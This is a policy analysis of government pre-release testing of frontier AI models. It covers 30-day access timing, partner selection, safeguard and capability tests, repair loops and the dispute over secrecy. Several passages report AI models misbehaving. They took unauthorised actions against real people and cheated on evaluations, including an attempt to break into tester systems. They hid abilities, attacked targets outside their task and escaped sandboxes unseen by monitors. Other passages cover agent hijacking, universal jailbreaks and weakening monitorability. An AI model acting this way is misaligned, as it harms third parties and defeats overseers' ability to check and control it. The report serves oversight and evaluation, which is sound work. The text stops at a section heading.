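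CAISI routinely reduces the safeguards, but tests in Britain in July 2026 showed how this can go wrong. To measure the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately turned off key cyber-safety classifiers and given the models internet access. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, tried to manipulate software maintainers there, and sent deceptive emails. Nolan reports that the institute traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours but still doesn't fully understand why the models turned to real targets.

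Because the institute had changed two things at once, nobody can tell how much the missing classifiers contributed. The cautious approach is to cut off internet access whenever the safeguards are down, but some hacking tests are unrealistic without that access. The institute is building network controls and real-time monitoring instead. A plan to keep a model offline can also fail. Meta disclosed in August that its Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems after Irregular, an outside evaluator, mistakenly gave it internet access. An agreement should therefore name who is responsible for isolating the model and who pays if the isolation fails.

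Sharing internal documents takes little effort and can save testers a lot of time. If the developer's own staff have seen the model cheat on tests or try to leave its test environment, a page of notes about it could save CAISI weeks of searching, and CAISI may have only four weeks under the framework. The developer's lawyers will be less keen to share, because the Federal Trade Commission is already demanding safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a frank memo written for CAISI might end up in that investigation. One compromise is to let testers read the documents on the company's premises without keeping copies.

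Developers have stronger reasons to refuse a request for the weights than any other request for access. With the weights, testers can imitate a thief who retrains the model to remove its refusals, which matters most if the developer plans to publish the weights or guards them badly. For a closed model with good security, testers can learn most of what they need from two versions, one with the safeguards customers will get and one with reduced safeguards. They may still need the weights for the classified benchmark if the NSA can run it only on its own machines.

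### Planning the calendar

Many news reports get the 30-day period wrong. Forlini and SiliconANGLE describe it as the time before public release, and Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026) counts it back from the "planned release". Under the order, government access can start at most 30 days before the day the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". The public gets the model after the partners do, so officials see it earlier than those reports suggest. The word "other" also implies that the government counts as the first trusted partner.

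Suppose a developer wants its partners to have a model on 1 March 2027:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | The developer asks whether the model is covered and negotiates the agreement and the form of access |
| 30 January 2027 | Government access can begin, 30 days before the partners get the model |
| 1 March 2027 | Trusted partners receive the model |
| 14 March 2027 | The public gets it, if the partner stage lasts 13 days, as OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 did |

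A developer that relied on the news reports would count back from 14 March and open access on 12 February, which would give officials 17 days instead of 30 before the partners joined them.

The first and last dates in the table are only examples. Trump's order sets no minimum gap between release to partners and release to the public, so the developer could release the model to everyone on 2 March, though defenders would then have had only one day to use it beforehand. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered ten days, starting on 19 February, would still comply with the order, although officials might be unhappy about it.

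If the developer has to postpone the partners' date by a week, to 8 March, officials who started on 30 January will have had the model for 37 days. The order does not specify whether the developer can end their access on day 30 or has to restart the count. A sentence in the agreement could settle this.

At the August meeting, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. This makes the results more useful, because a model can change a lot in its last weeks of training, but it leaves little time for repairs. If testers find a serious weakness on 25 February, the developer has four days to fix it before the partners arrive. The developer could ease this time pressure by giving CAISI an earlier version in the autumn, under their separate agreement, and reserving the 30 days for the nearly finished version. CAISI's announcements set no time limit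 on testing.

Customers also have to plan around the review. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* warns that the review could delay new capabilities for companies whose business depends on adopting them early. For example, a start-up that builds a coding tool on someone else's model would be unwise to promise its own customers a launch date before the review ends.

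### Selecting trusted partners

Developers are to "collaborate" with the government to choose the trusted partners. Fenwick calls the criteria "still-undefined", and the White House has not published a list of partners.

Software makers and security firms should probably get access before the rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities that the order mentions among the possible users of covered models. A rural hospital can't rewrite the software it buys. If the model finds a flaw in a patient-records system, the company that makes the system has to fix it, and the fix then protects every hospital that installs it. Adding partners speeds up repairs but also gives more people the chance to leak or misuse the model.

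The order uses the word "collaborate" without specifying who decides when a developer and officials disagree. Anthropic and officials had already clashed over who could use the first version of Mythos, while OpenAI let officials comment on its list of GPT-5.6 partners. The order gives officials no express veto, but a developer that ignores an objection may have trouble with them later, so it would help to agree on a procedure for handling objections before naming any partners.

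Foreign partners are the hardest case. According to Stan, the July talks were supposed to clarify who gets access in the United States and abroad. After the August meeting it was still unclear whether any foreign government could qualify. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In October, Conner still listed as an open question whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments. Developers need to know because the UK's AI Security Institute also tests their models. In the example above, if sharing were banned until the partner stage, British testers would have to wait until at least 1 March.

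Early access is valuable, so the choice of partners creates a risk of favouritism. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner also wrote, describes a hypothetical in which officials secretly give the Republican National Committee a new model before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened. Commercial favouritism seems likelier, since a security firm that gets a model a month early could win customers from one that doesn't. A developer can protect itself a little by recording why it proposed each partner, in case a firm that missed out complains to Congress.

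## Testing the model and repairing what is found

On 25 September 2025, CAISI announced that it and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find security problems in the companies' AI systems. The announcement, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), is short and contains no figures, but both companies had described the work on 12 September. Their accounts are still among the most detailed public descriptions of what CAISI does once it has access to a model.

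### The joint work of 2025

CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and operates a computer for a customer. OpenAI gave the team early access to learn the agent's design, and the team later attacked the released version. The team found two software vulnerabilities, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). At first CAISI thought both were useless to attackers because other protections prevented their use. The team then combined them with a model vulnerability that let an attacker hijack the agent, making it follow the attacker's instructions instead of the customer's. The combined attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have used it to control the computer systems the agent had access to and to impersonate the customer on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

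A team that tested only the software or only the model would probably have missed this attack. Customers were already using the product when CAISI found the attack, so government testing can still be useful after release.

AISI worked on a different danger, the use of chatbots to help make biological weapons. From May 2025 its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, methods of getting past a model's safeguards that work for almost any harmful request. They attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked it again. The two teams met about once a week until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product's code, corrected how it enforced its policies, or retrained its classifiers. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they set off many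 alarms while developing one. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the tests, but an ordinary attacker who set off that many alarms would probably have been banned.

Anthropic let both institutes attack several versions of its classifiers, before and after it released models such as Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers got some attacks through by planting misleading text, and others by disguising harmful requests so that the classifiers did not recognise them. They also built a system that automatically improved their attacks. Anthropic patched some weaknesses one at a time, but it redesigned its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak because a patch would have left similar ones working.

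Both accounts come from companies that wanted to show that voluntary cooperation works. Anthropic gives no repair times. OpenAI fixed specific flaws in one product in one business day but spent about three months strengthening its biological safeguards, so the one-day figure is not a good guide to how long a repair takes.

The two institutes' first joint pre-release tests, in late 2024, were simpler. The institutes gave Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 sets of questions and exercises shortly before the models were released. The American institute found that o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model tested. Testers now need much harder exercises, because the best models can break into whole networks.

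### What capability tests and safeguard tests can show

A capability test measures how much a model could help an attacker, so testers usually turn the safeguards down or off. A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get that help from the version customers will use.

| | Capability test | Safeguard test |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Safeguards reduced or off | The version customers will get, or one layer of its safeguards at a time |
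| What a bad result shows | The model has the ability, at least in test conditions | At least one way past the safeguards exists |
| What it leaves open | Whether the public can use the ability, and whether it works against a well-defended target | Whether ordinary criminals could find that way or afford it |
| Why a good result may mislead | The testers lacked time or good tools | The testers missed a way through |

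CAISI has paused its public reports on model reviews, so the most detailed results from 2026 are British. On 1 December AISI published results from a capability test on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far (a cyber range is a simulated network where people or models can practise attacks). In an earlier range, The Last Ones, AISI planted a route for the attacker to find in a small, weakly defended network. It planted none in Zero Energy, whose security design also went through a review, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

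GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts, without human help. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose release officials had slowed in June, never succeeded, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Until April, no model had completed even The Last Ones. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now in response to the new result, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

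The result is strong evidence of a jump in ability, but it does not show that anyone with a subscription could do the same, because AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the simulated network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might notice the intrusion in the first hour and cut it off. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are also weaker evidence than they look, because a model that fails in one test might succeed with better tools and more time.

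AISI has also found ways around developers' safeguards. When it tested GPT-5.5 earlier in 2026, its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, according to The Decoder. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied, including in longer exchanges where the model acts as an agent. With GPT-5.6, AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. The security site Penligent, summarising OpenAI's account, adds that the model appeared to keep its full hacking ability under these jailbreaks.

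A single jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail, but not that it is likely to fail in practice. *FAR.AI*, a research organisation, therefore estimates how much money an attacker would have to spend to break a model's safeguards reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four leading models and reports that this cost differs more than a hundredfold between them. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak costing less than about $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

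FAR.AI's estimate sounds better than AISI's result for GPT-5.6, but the two are compatible. AISI's experts attacked versions from before the launch, and OpenAI then dealt with the specific jailbreaks they reported. FAR.AI published its estimate three weeks after the launch. A price is also more useful to officials than a yes or no, because $14,000 would deter a casual attacker but not a foreign intelligence service.

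AISI now also tests what a model does when nobody asks it for anything harmful. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI gave the model simulated cybersecurity exercises and checked whether it attacked targets outside the task. Other AI models simulated the whole environment, so nothing it did could reach a real person. GPT-6 Astra made such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AISI had turned off the classifiers meant to block this behaviour, so the test measured what the model attempts rather than what would get through in ordinary use. A model could do well on a safeguard test and badly on this one, because refusing a criminal's request is a different skill from staying within the limits of a legitimate job.

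### What a 1% failure rate means

Developers often describe a safeguard by the share of harmful requests it blocks. Suppose a filter blocks 99%, so that each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through. Suppose also that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of the next. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

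1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

If 1% of attempts get past a developer's filter, an attacker has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts, and a more than 99% chance in 500. If the developer improves the filter so that only 0.1% of attempts get through, the chance over 100 attempts falls to about 10%. But an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts still has about a 63% chance.

Real attempts are not independent. Suppose an attacker knows 100 methods, one that always works and 99 that never do. If they pick a method at random, they have a 1% chance of success, just as in the first example. If they repeat that method 100 times, their chance is still 1%, because a method that failed once will fail every time. If they try each method once, they are certain to succeed, and they can reuse the method that worked as often as they like. So a 1% chance on a single attempt can mean a 1%,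 63% or 100% chance over 100 attempts, depending on how the attacker behaves.

Attackers also improve their chances by learning from failures, but developers limit their attempts by banning accounts that set off too many alarms. With a ban after ten attempts, the attacker in the independent case would have only about a 10% chance of success per account, though they could open another one.

The 1% also depends on which requests the testers used. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports tests of whether the model follows malicious instructions hidden in material that it reads. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 100% of the attacks in one test set but 91% in another, which contained stronger attacks in largely the same format. OpenAI also warns that the error rates in its main content tests do not represent average use, because it built those tests around cases that earlier models had handled badly.

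Testers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. For *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. It counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. A threshold of three judges could have produced a higher success rate from the same answers.

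Anthropic's figure of "over 99%" for the classifier that helped bring Fable 5 back has the same limitation because it covers only one technique. To use such a figure, officials need to know which attacks the testers tried, how many attempts each attacker got, and whether the attackers could adapt. They also need the false alarm rate, since a filter that blocked everything would score 100%. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. It admits that they also hinder harmless users, who can retry a blocked request on a weaker model.

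### From a report to a release decision

OpenAI summarises its routine for jailbreaks as "reproduce, mitigate and retest". With the steps before and after, the full loop looks like this under a voluntary agreement:

1. **Report.** The government's testers decide what is worth reporting, and send the developer a record of what they did and how the model responded. A good record is also a set of instructions for an attacker, so both sides have to store it securely.
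2. **Reproduce.** The developer's engineers repeat the attack. If it fails, they have to find out whether the testers were wrong or had a different version of the model.
3. **Rank.** The developer decides how serious the weakness is. A jailbreak that works for every request and needs little skill should come before one that gets a single mediocre answer after days of work. Testers can argue for a higher rank but cannot impose one.
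4. **Fix.** The developer chooses between a quick patch and a redesign, as Anthropic had to in 2025.
5. **Retest.** The developer repeats the original attack and tries variations on it, and checks that the fix does not block too many harmless requests. Ideally the government's testers do this too, because they don't have a launch date to meet.
6. **Decide.** The developer decides whether to release the model, and officials can only advise.

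The sixth step worked differently for Fable 5. The export controls let CAISI and the NSA insist on further fixes. A US official told Axios that various agency heads then approved the changes one after another.

Fixes are often partial. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI broke them, then released the model even though a configuration problem had kept AISI from checking how well the final version worked. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 after addressing the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, although AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

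AISI found a universal jailbreak in every round of testing, so a rule against releasing a model until testers find none would probably stop every release. Developers instead have to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and they have several options between releasing the model to everyone and holding it back. A developer can start with a small group of customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, and continue testing safeguards during the preview. It can also reserve the most dangerous abilities for customers it has checked, as OpenAI does for some cybersecurity and biology work.

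Without a law or an export control, officials who think a fix is inadequate can object, ask for more time, or warn the developer that they may use other powers. It would help if, before testing, both sides agreed which results should delay a release. Otherwise they will argue about this in the last week before release, when the developer has already told its customers the date.

### Flaws that a model finds in other software

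A model may also find flaws in other people's software, which the model's developer can report but not repair. Before the maintainers write a patch, someone has to confirm that each flaw is real and check whether anybody has already reported it.

Section 2(d) of EO 14409 directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for this work by 2 July 2026. According to the White House text, the clearinghouse should coordinate scanning so that organisations do not search the same code. It should also confirm the flaws they find and decide which to fix first. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle and said it had already begun to receive and prioritise reports, but did not say how many.

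Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not order companies to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes. Protecting the data matters because a central list of unpatched flaws at power companies and banks would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

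In August, CISA and the Treasury launched a tool that identifies duplicate vulnerability reports and helps confirm new ones (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Duplicates waste a lot of time when several companies run similar models on the same popular software. Experts told Geller (2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*) that the government's promises were overblown, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

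Fixing flaws is harder than finding them. *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that analysts doubted from the start whether Gold Eagle could get flaws fixed, and worried less about whether it could find them. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its models, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). About 4% of the total were therefore marked as fixed. Some maintainers may have fixed a flaw without anyone updating the ledger, and some reports may be recent, but the backlog is plainly large.

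A model can produce a report in minutes, while a maintainer (often a volunteer) has to understand the flaw, write a patch and check that it breaks nothing else. Gold Eagle can sort the reports, but most of the delay will remain unless it also funds maintainers or writes good patches for them.

The backlog also matters for the release decision. If a new model finds 1,000 serious flaws during the review and maintainers have patched only 40 by launch day, an attacker who gets past the model's safeguards could use it to find many of the other 960. EO 14409 does not make release depend on how many of these flaws have been patched, but a developer could choose to send maintainers the most dangerous reports first and wait for those patches before releasing the model.

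### What testing before release can miss

Time is the most obvious limit on testing, since officials may have a model for only the 30 days the framework allows. AISI's testers found some of their jailbreaks within hours, but checking a result properly can take much longer, particularly when the model cheats.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked for cheating attempted it some of the time. AISI defines cheating as any shortcut that breaks the rules or goes outside the task, such as looking up the solution online or attacking the software that runs the test. In one case, the testers had accidentally set an impossible task. The model wrote a program, ran it on an outside internet service and tried to get into AISI's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

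Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates them by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks they can complete. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, according to Forkast. That range is too wide to be much help to an official deciding whether a model is dangerous. Asking models whether they cheated doesn't help much either. In AISI's experiments, models did not reliably admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI reads through the records of its published tests by hand to catch cheating, and warns that pressure to work quickly may leave outside testers too little time to do the same.

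A model could also deliberately underperform on a test. In December 2025 AISI reported that models could hide their abilities when told to, but that it had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Since then, Apollo Research has evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI and reported that the model reasoned about the test environment itself, according to Callahan. This doesn't prove that the model changed its answers, but a test is less informative if the model can detect that it is being tested.

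Testing also carries risks that can interrupt it. The British tests in which models attacked real people and organisations came from a single hacking challenge. AISI had run it 122 times, and models took unauthorised action in ten of those runs, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. AISI then paused its most dangerous cyber tests. It resumed most of its testing around 1 October, after tightening internet access and starting to monitor tests as they ran, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also promised to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests and the conditions for stopping them. These precautions are sensible, but they will take up part of an already short review before release.

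On 2 December 2026 AISI reported that models are also becoming harder to monitor. Developers commonly monitor an AI model by having another model read its actions, its written reasoning or both. AISI has been using its tests before release to track whether this still works. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

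*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), an article from the Chinese news site Phoenix, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best previous model had solved problems that would take about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can't detect a plan that the model forms without writing it down.

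In another experiment, AISI told models to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off.

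Monitors still catch a good deal, and AISI thinks they remain useful. But developers rely on them after a release to notice whatever the testers missed, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) suggests that monitoring is becoming less effective while the models are getting better at hacking.

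## Judging whether an engagement did its job

A legislator or a customer can't rerun the government's tests, and the most important results may be classified. But they can learn a lot about whether a review was useful or a formality from ordinary information, such as dates, version names and who wrote the report. Some of this is in the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. Six questions cover most of what an outsider needs to ask.

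| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Sign that something went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Did testers have the right model? | A system card or tester's report that names the model and its safeguard settings | Testers had only a weaker model from the same family, or only a version that refused to show its abilities |
| Did customers get the version that testers had? | A version name or date that matches the released model | The developer retrained the model or changed its safeguards after the last test |
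| Was there time to fix what testers found? | The dates of first access, first findings and release | Testers delivered their findings the day before the launch, or after it |
| Were the testers independent and competent? | Who paid them, who could edit their report, and what they have tested before | The developer chose the tests and approved the text |
| Did the findings change the release? | A result from before a fix and another from after it | The developer thanks its testers but names nothing that it changed |
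| Is there a public record? | A CAISI report, an unclassified summary or a tester's own account | The only source is a press statement |

These signs are reasons to ask more questions, but some have innocent explanations. For example, the developer may have changed nothing because testers found nothing serious.

Which version of a model was tested is easy to overlook. AISI tested GPT-5.5, for example, but could not check how well the final safeguards worked before the release. A customer told only that AISI had tested the model would have learned little about the safeguards in the released version.

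System cards also warrant some suspicion, because the developer decides what goes in them. A reader can at least compare a card with the previous one and ask about any test that has disappeared. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, makes a more thorough comparison, using four earlier Anthropic cards and cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are, not how safe the models are.

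The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the private tester SecureBio, is a good example of a record. It covers the biological risks of a model that OpenAI released on 17 November. SecureBio got access on 26 October and sent preliminary findings four days later, which left OpenAI 18 days to act on them before release. On 6 November it received updated versions close to the ones OpenAI planned to launch, and it delivered its final report on 13 November. The report also lists the safeguard settings of the versions SecureBio tested, including one version with almost all biological safeguards removed.

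SecureBio found that an early version of OpenAI's model, with its separate biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening (presumably the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders). OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so customers were probably never exposed to the weakness, but the finding led OpenAI to repair one layer of protection. SecureBio described the versions, the dates and the fix in three short paragraphs, without including anything that would help an attacker. A government agency could publish the same kind of summary.

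### Applying the questions to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Before launch, OpenAI said it would work with "relevant government agencies" to test the model's capabilities.

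An outsider can verify that one government agency tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, because AISI has described the tests it ran. American testing is much harder to check. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an announcement from two days before the launch, names no government tester, and neither does the safety overview that opens OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). CAISI has an agreement to test OpenAI's models, so it probably had access. But officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of any American test.

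**The right model.** Astra is very likely a covered frontier model under EO 14409, because it is clearly more capable than GPT-5.6, which officials already considered close to Mythos's level. The government has not published a list of covered models, so this is an inference.

An engagement should test the version that customers will get. AISI tested Astra with some safeguards turned off, which is a sensible way to learn what a model attempts but reveals little about how the product behaves. OpenAI was still running a new round of attacks on its safeguards on 1 September, so anyone who finished testing in mid-August may have seen different protections from those that customers got.

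OpenAI made time for repairs by delaying parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It is unclear how much of that time government testers had. To have the model for a full 30 days before the launch, they would have needed it by 4 August, the day White House staff took companies through the voluntary framework, or earlier if trusted partners were to get it before the public. CAISI could have started sooner under its own agreement.

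AISI's work was most valuable for its independence, because its results complicate OpenAI's. The company ran "honeypot" tests, which tempt a model to attack the systems around a task instead of solving it. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. AISI used different simulated exercises and found that Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Both results can be correct, since a model may behave well in one setting and badly in another. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the card that an absence of failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A customer who had read only the original card would have had too favorable a view of Astra's behavior.

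**Effect on the release.** OpenAI limited the launch, at first giving access for advanced cybersecurity work only to a small group of testers. It attributes its precautions to its own assessment and to the lessons of the July attack on Hugging Face. There is no public evidence that a government finding changed anything, though one may have.

**The record.** The system card has a dated change log, which is good practice. For example, it shows that OpenAI corrected some health results on 22 September because it had set up the original tests wrongly. AISI published its results from Zero Energy, a simulated corporate network, on 1 December, 89 days after the launch. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 attempts before an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. That result is useful to companies defending their networks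 now, but it came too late to help customers decide whether to adopt the model on launch day.

This evidence suggests that the British government tested Astra seriously, but it doesn't show how much testing the American government did. OpenAI could partly clarify this by naming the American agencies and giving the dates they had access.

### The dispute over secrecy

Much of the uncertainty comes from the White House's decision to keep the voluntary framework private. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The day before, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups had asked Trump to release it. The groups ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. In their letter, they accept that officials may need to withhold parts for national security,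 but ask for the standards, structure and operational details.

Officials have a reasonable case for keeping the tests themselves secret. If the tests were published, developers could train on them, and foreign governments would learn which abilities worry the United States most. Publishing a precise threshold would also let a developer aim just below it. But these reasons don't explain why the deadlines, the appeals procedure (if there is one) or the rules for choosing partners should be secret. Forlini reported in August that it was unclear whether the motive for secrecy was national security, a wish to avoid input from outside experts, or something else.

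Export controls offer a precedent for partial disclosure. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that for decades the government published technical thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. She wants officials to publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and how the NSA director decides. She also wants them to release yearly figures on how many models they reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the outcomes were, and to announce promptly when a review led to restrictions.

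Officials could produce the yearly figures with very little work. The figures might reveal more than De Mooy intends, because only a few companies build covered models and readers could often guess which one had failed. That seems tolerable, since a restriction on a major model would become public anyway. A bigger risk is that companies would use a completed review as a seal of approval. De Mooy suggests letting companies advertise their reviews to encourage them to take part. But AISI found ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round of testing before the launch, so "completed government review" could easily mislead a hospital choosing a chatbot. Any advertisement of a review should name the version and what the testers examined.

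CAISI published its reports until officials told it to stop. In a letter released on 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and the companies that build tests. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that CAISI was expected to continue evaluating models internally. The public has therefore lost the results of work it is still paying for. Publishing again would mostly take time to remove dangerous details, as AISI does with the same companies' models.

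### The complaint of smaller laboratories

Smaller developers object that private rules favour the companies that attend the meetings. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials explained the framework. In its letter, the coalition warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry's largest firms shape the rules for their own benefit.

However, the framework reportedly covers only closed frontier models, so most small companies have nothing to submit and can release their models without waiting. Nolan notes that this could help them catch up. It also makes sense for officials with little time to talk first to the companies with the most dangerous models.

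The reply works for a company nowhere near the frontier, but not for one approaching it. Such a company might have to plan a launch without knowing whether officials will expect to see its model, while OpenAI and Google have read the draft. Even well-advised companies are unsure what they would gain by taking part, according to Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside*. Publishing the procedural parts of the framework would remove most of the unfairness with almost no downside.

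Letting any developer request a review would go further, and it would help open-model companies that want to reassure their customers. But government testers would spend time on harmless models that they could otherwise spend on future models like Mythos. A short screening test could keep most of the weaker models out of the queue.

### Separating the standard from the verdict

The NSA director both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that nobody outside this process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. A benchmark that is too easy would class harmless models as covered, and a badly built one might miss a dangerous model that uses unfamiliar methods.

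It isn't unusual for one agency to do both jobs. The Food and Drug Administration sets standards for medicines and approves them, but it publishes its standards and much of its reasoning, and a company can challenge its decisions in court. The NSA does its work on covered models in secret, and EO 14409 gives developers no right to sue over the result. The order does require the director to consult other officials, who may catch a political problem but are less likely to catch a faulty test.

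Liu proposes that the Department of War appoint outside assessors from federally funded research and development centres. These non-profits, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work mainly for the government under long-term contracts that restrict their outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal is based on FedRAMP, the government's programme for checking the security of cloud services, although FedRAMP's assessors are mostly private firms paid by the cloud companies.

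The Federation of American Scientists concedes that another assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have secure buildings, qualified staff and contracts with the department. It is probably right about money, but time is a bigger problem, since FedRAMP approvals have often taken many months and officials have a covered model for at most 30 days before the partners get it. If an outside assessor needed sole access for ten of those 30 days, the NSA would lose a third of its review time.

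The assessors would also be less independent than they look. They have no stake in the developers' success, but the department that includes the NSA pays for their work. The NSA itself sponsors one of the centres Liu names, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. A centre with a different sponsor should do the checking.

A less burdensome version would have an outside centre check the benchmark before the NSA uses it, then recheck a sample of the decisions each year. This would catch a faulty test without adding a step to every release. It would not help a developer who disputes a particular decision. De Mooy's proposal of a written explanation and an appeal to another authority would work better for that.

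Liu's other proposal is easier to support. NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A company that maintains software used in thousands of hospitals might qualify, whatever its size or political connections. Officials would have to handle more applications, and some firms would learn to tailor their descriptions of themselves to the criteria. But rejected applicants could see why they had failed, and journalists could check whether the companies with early access met the criteria. Officials could still keep the partners' names from attackers, since they could publish the criteria without listing who met them.

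### Staff, scope and the power to stop a release

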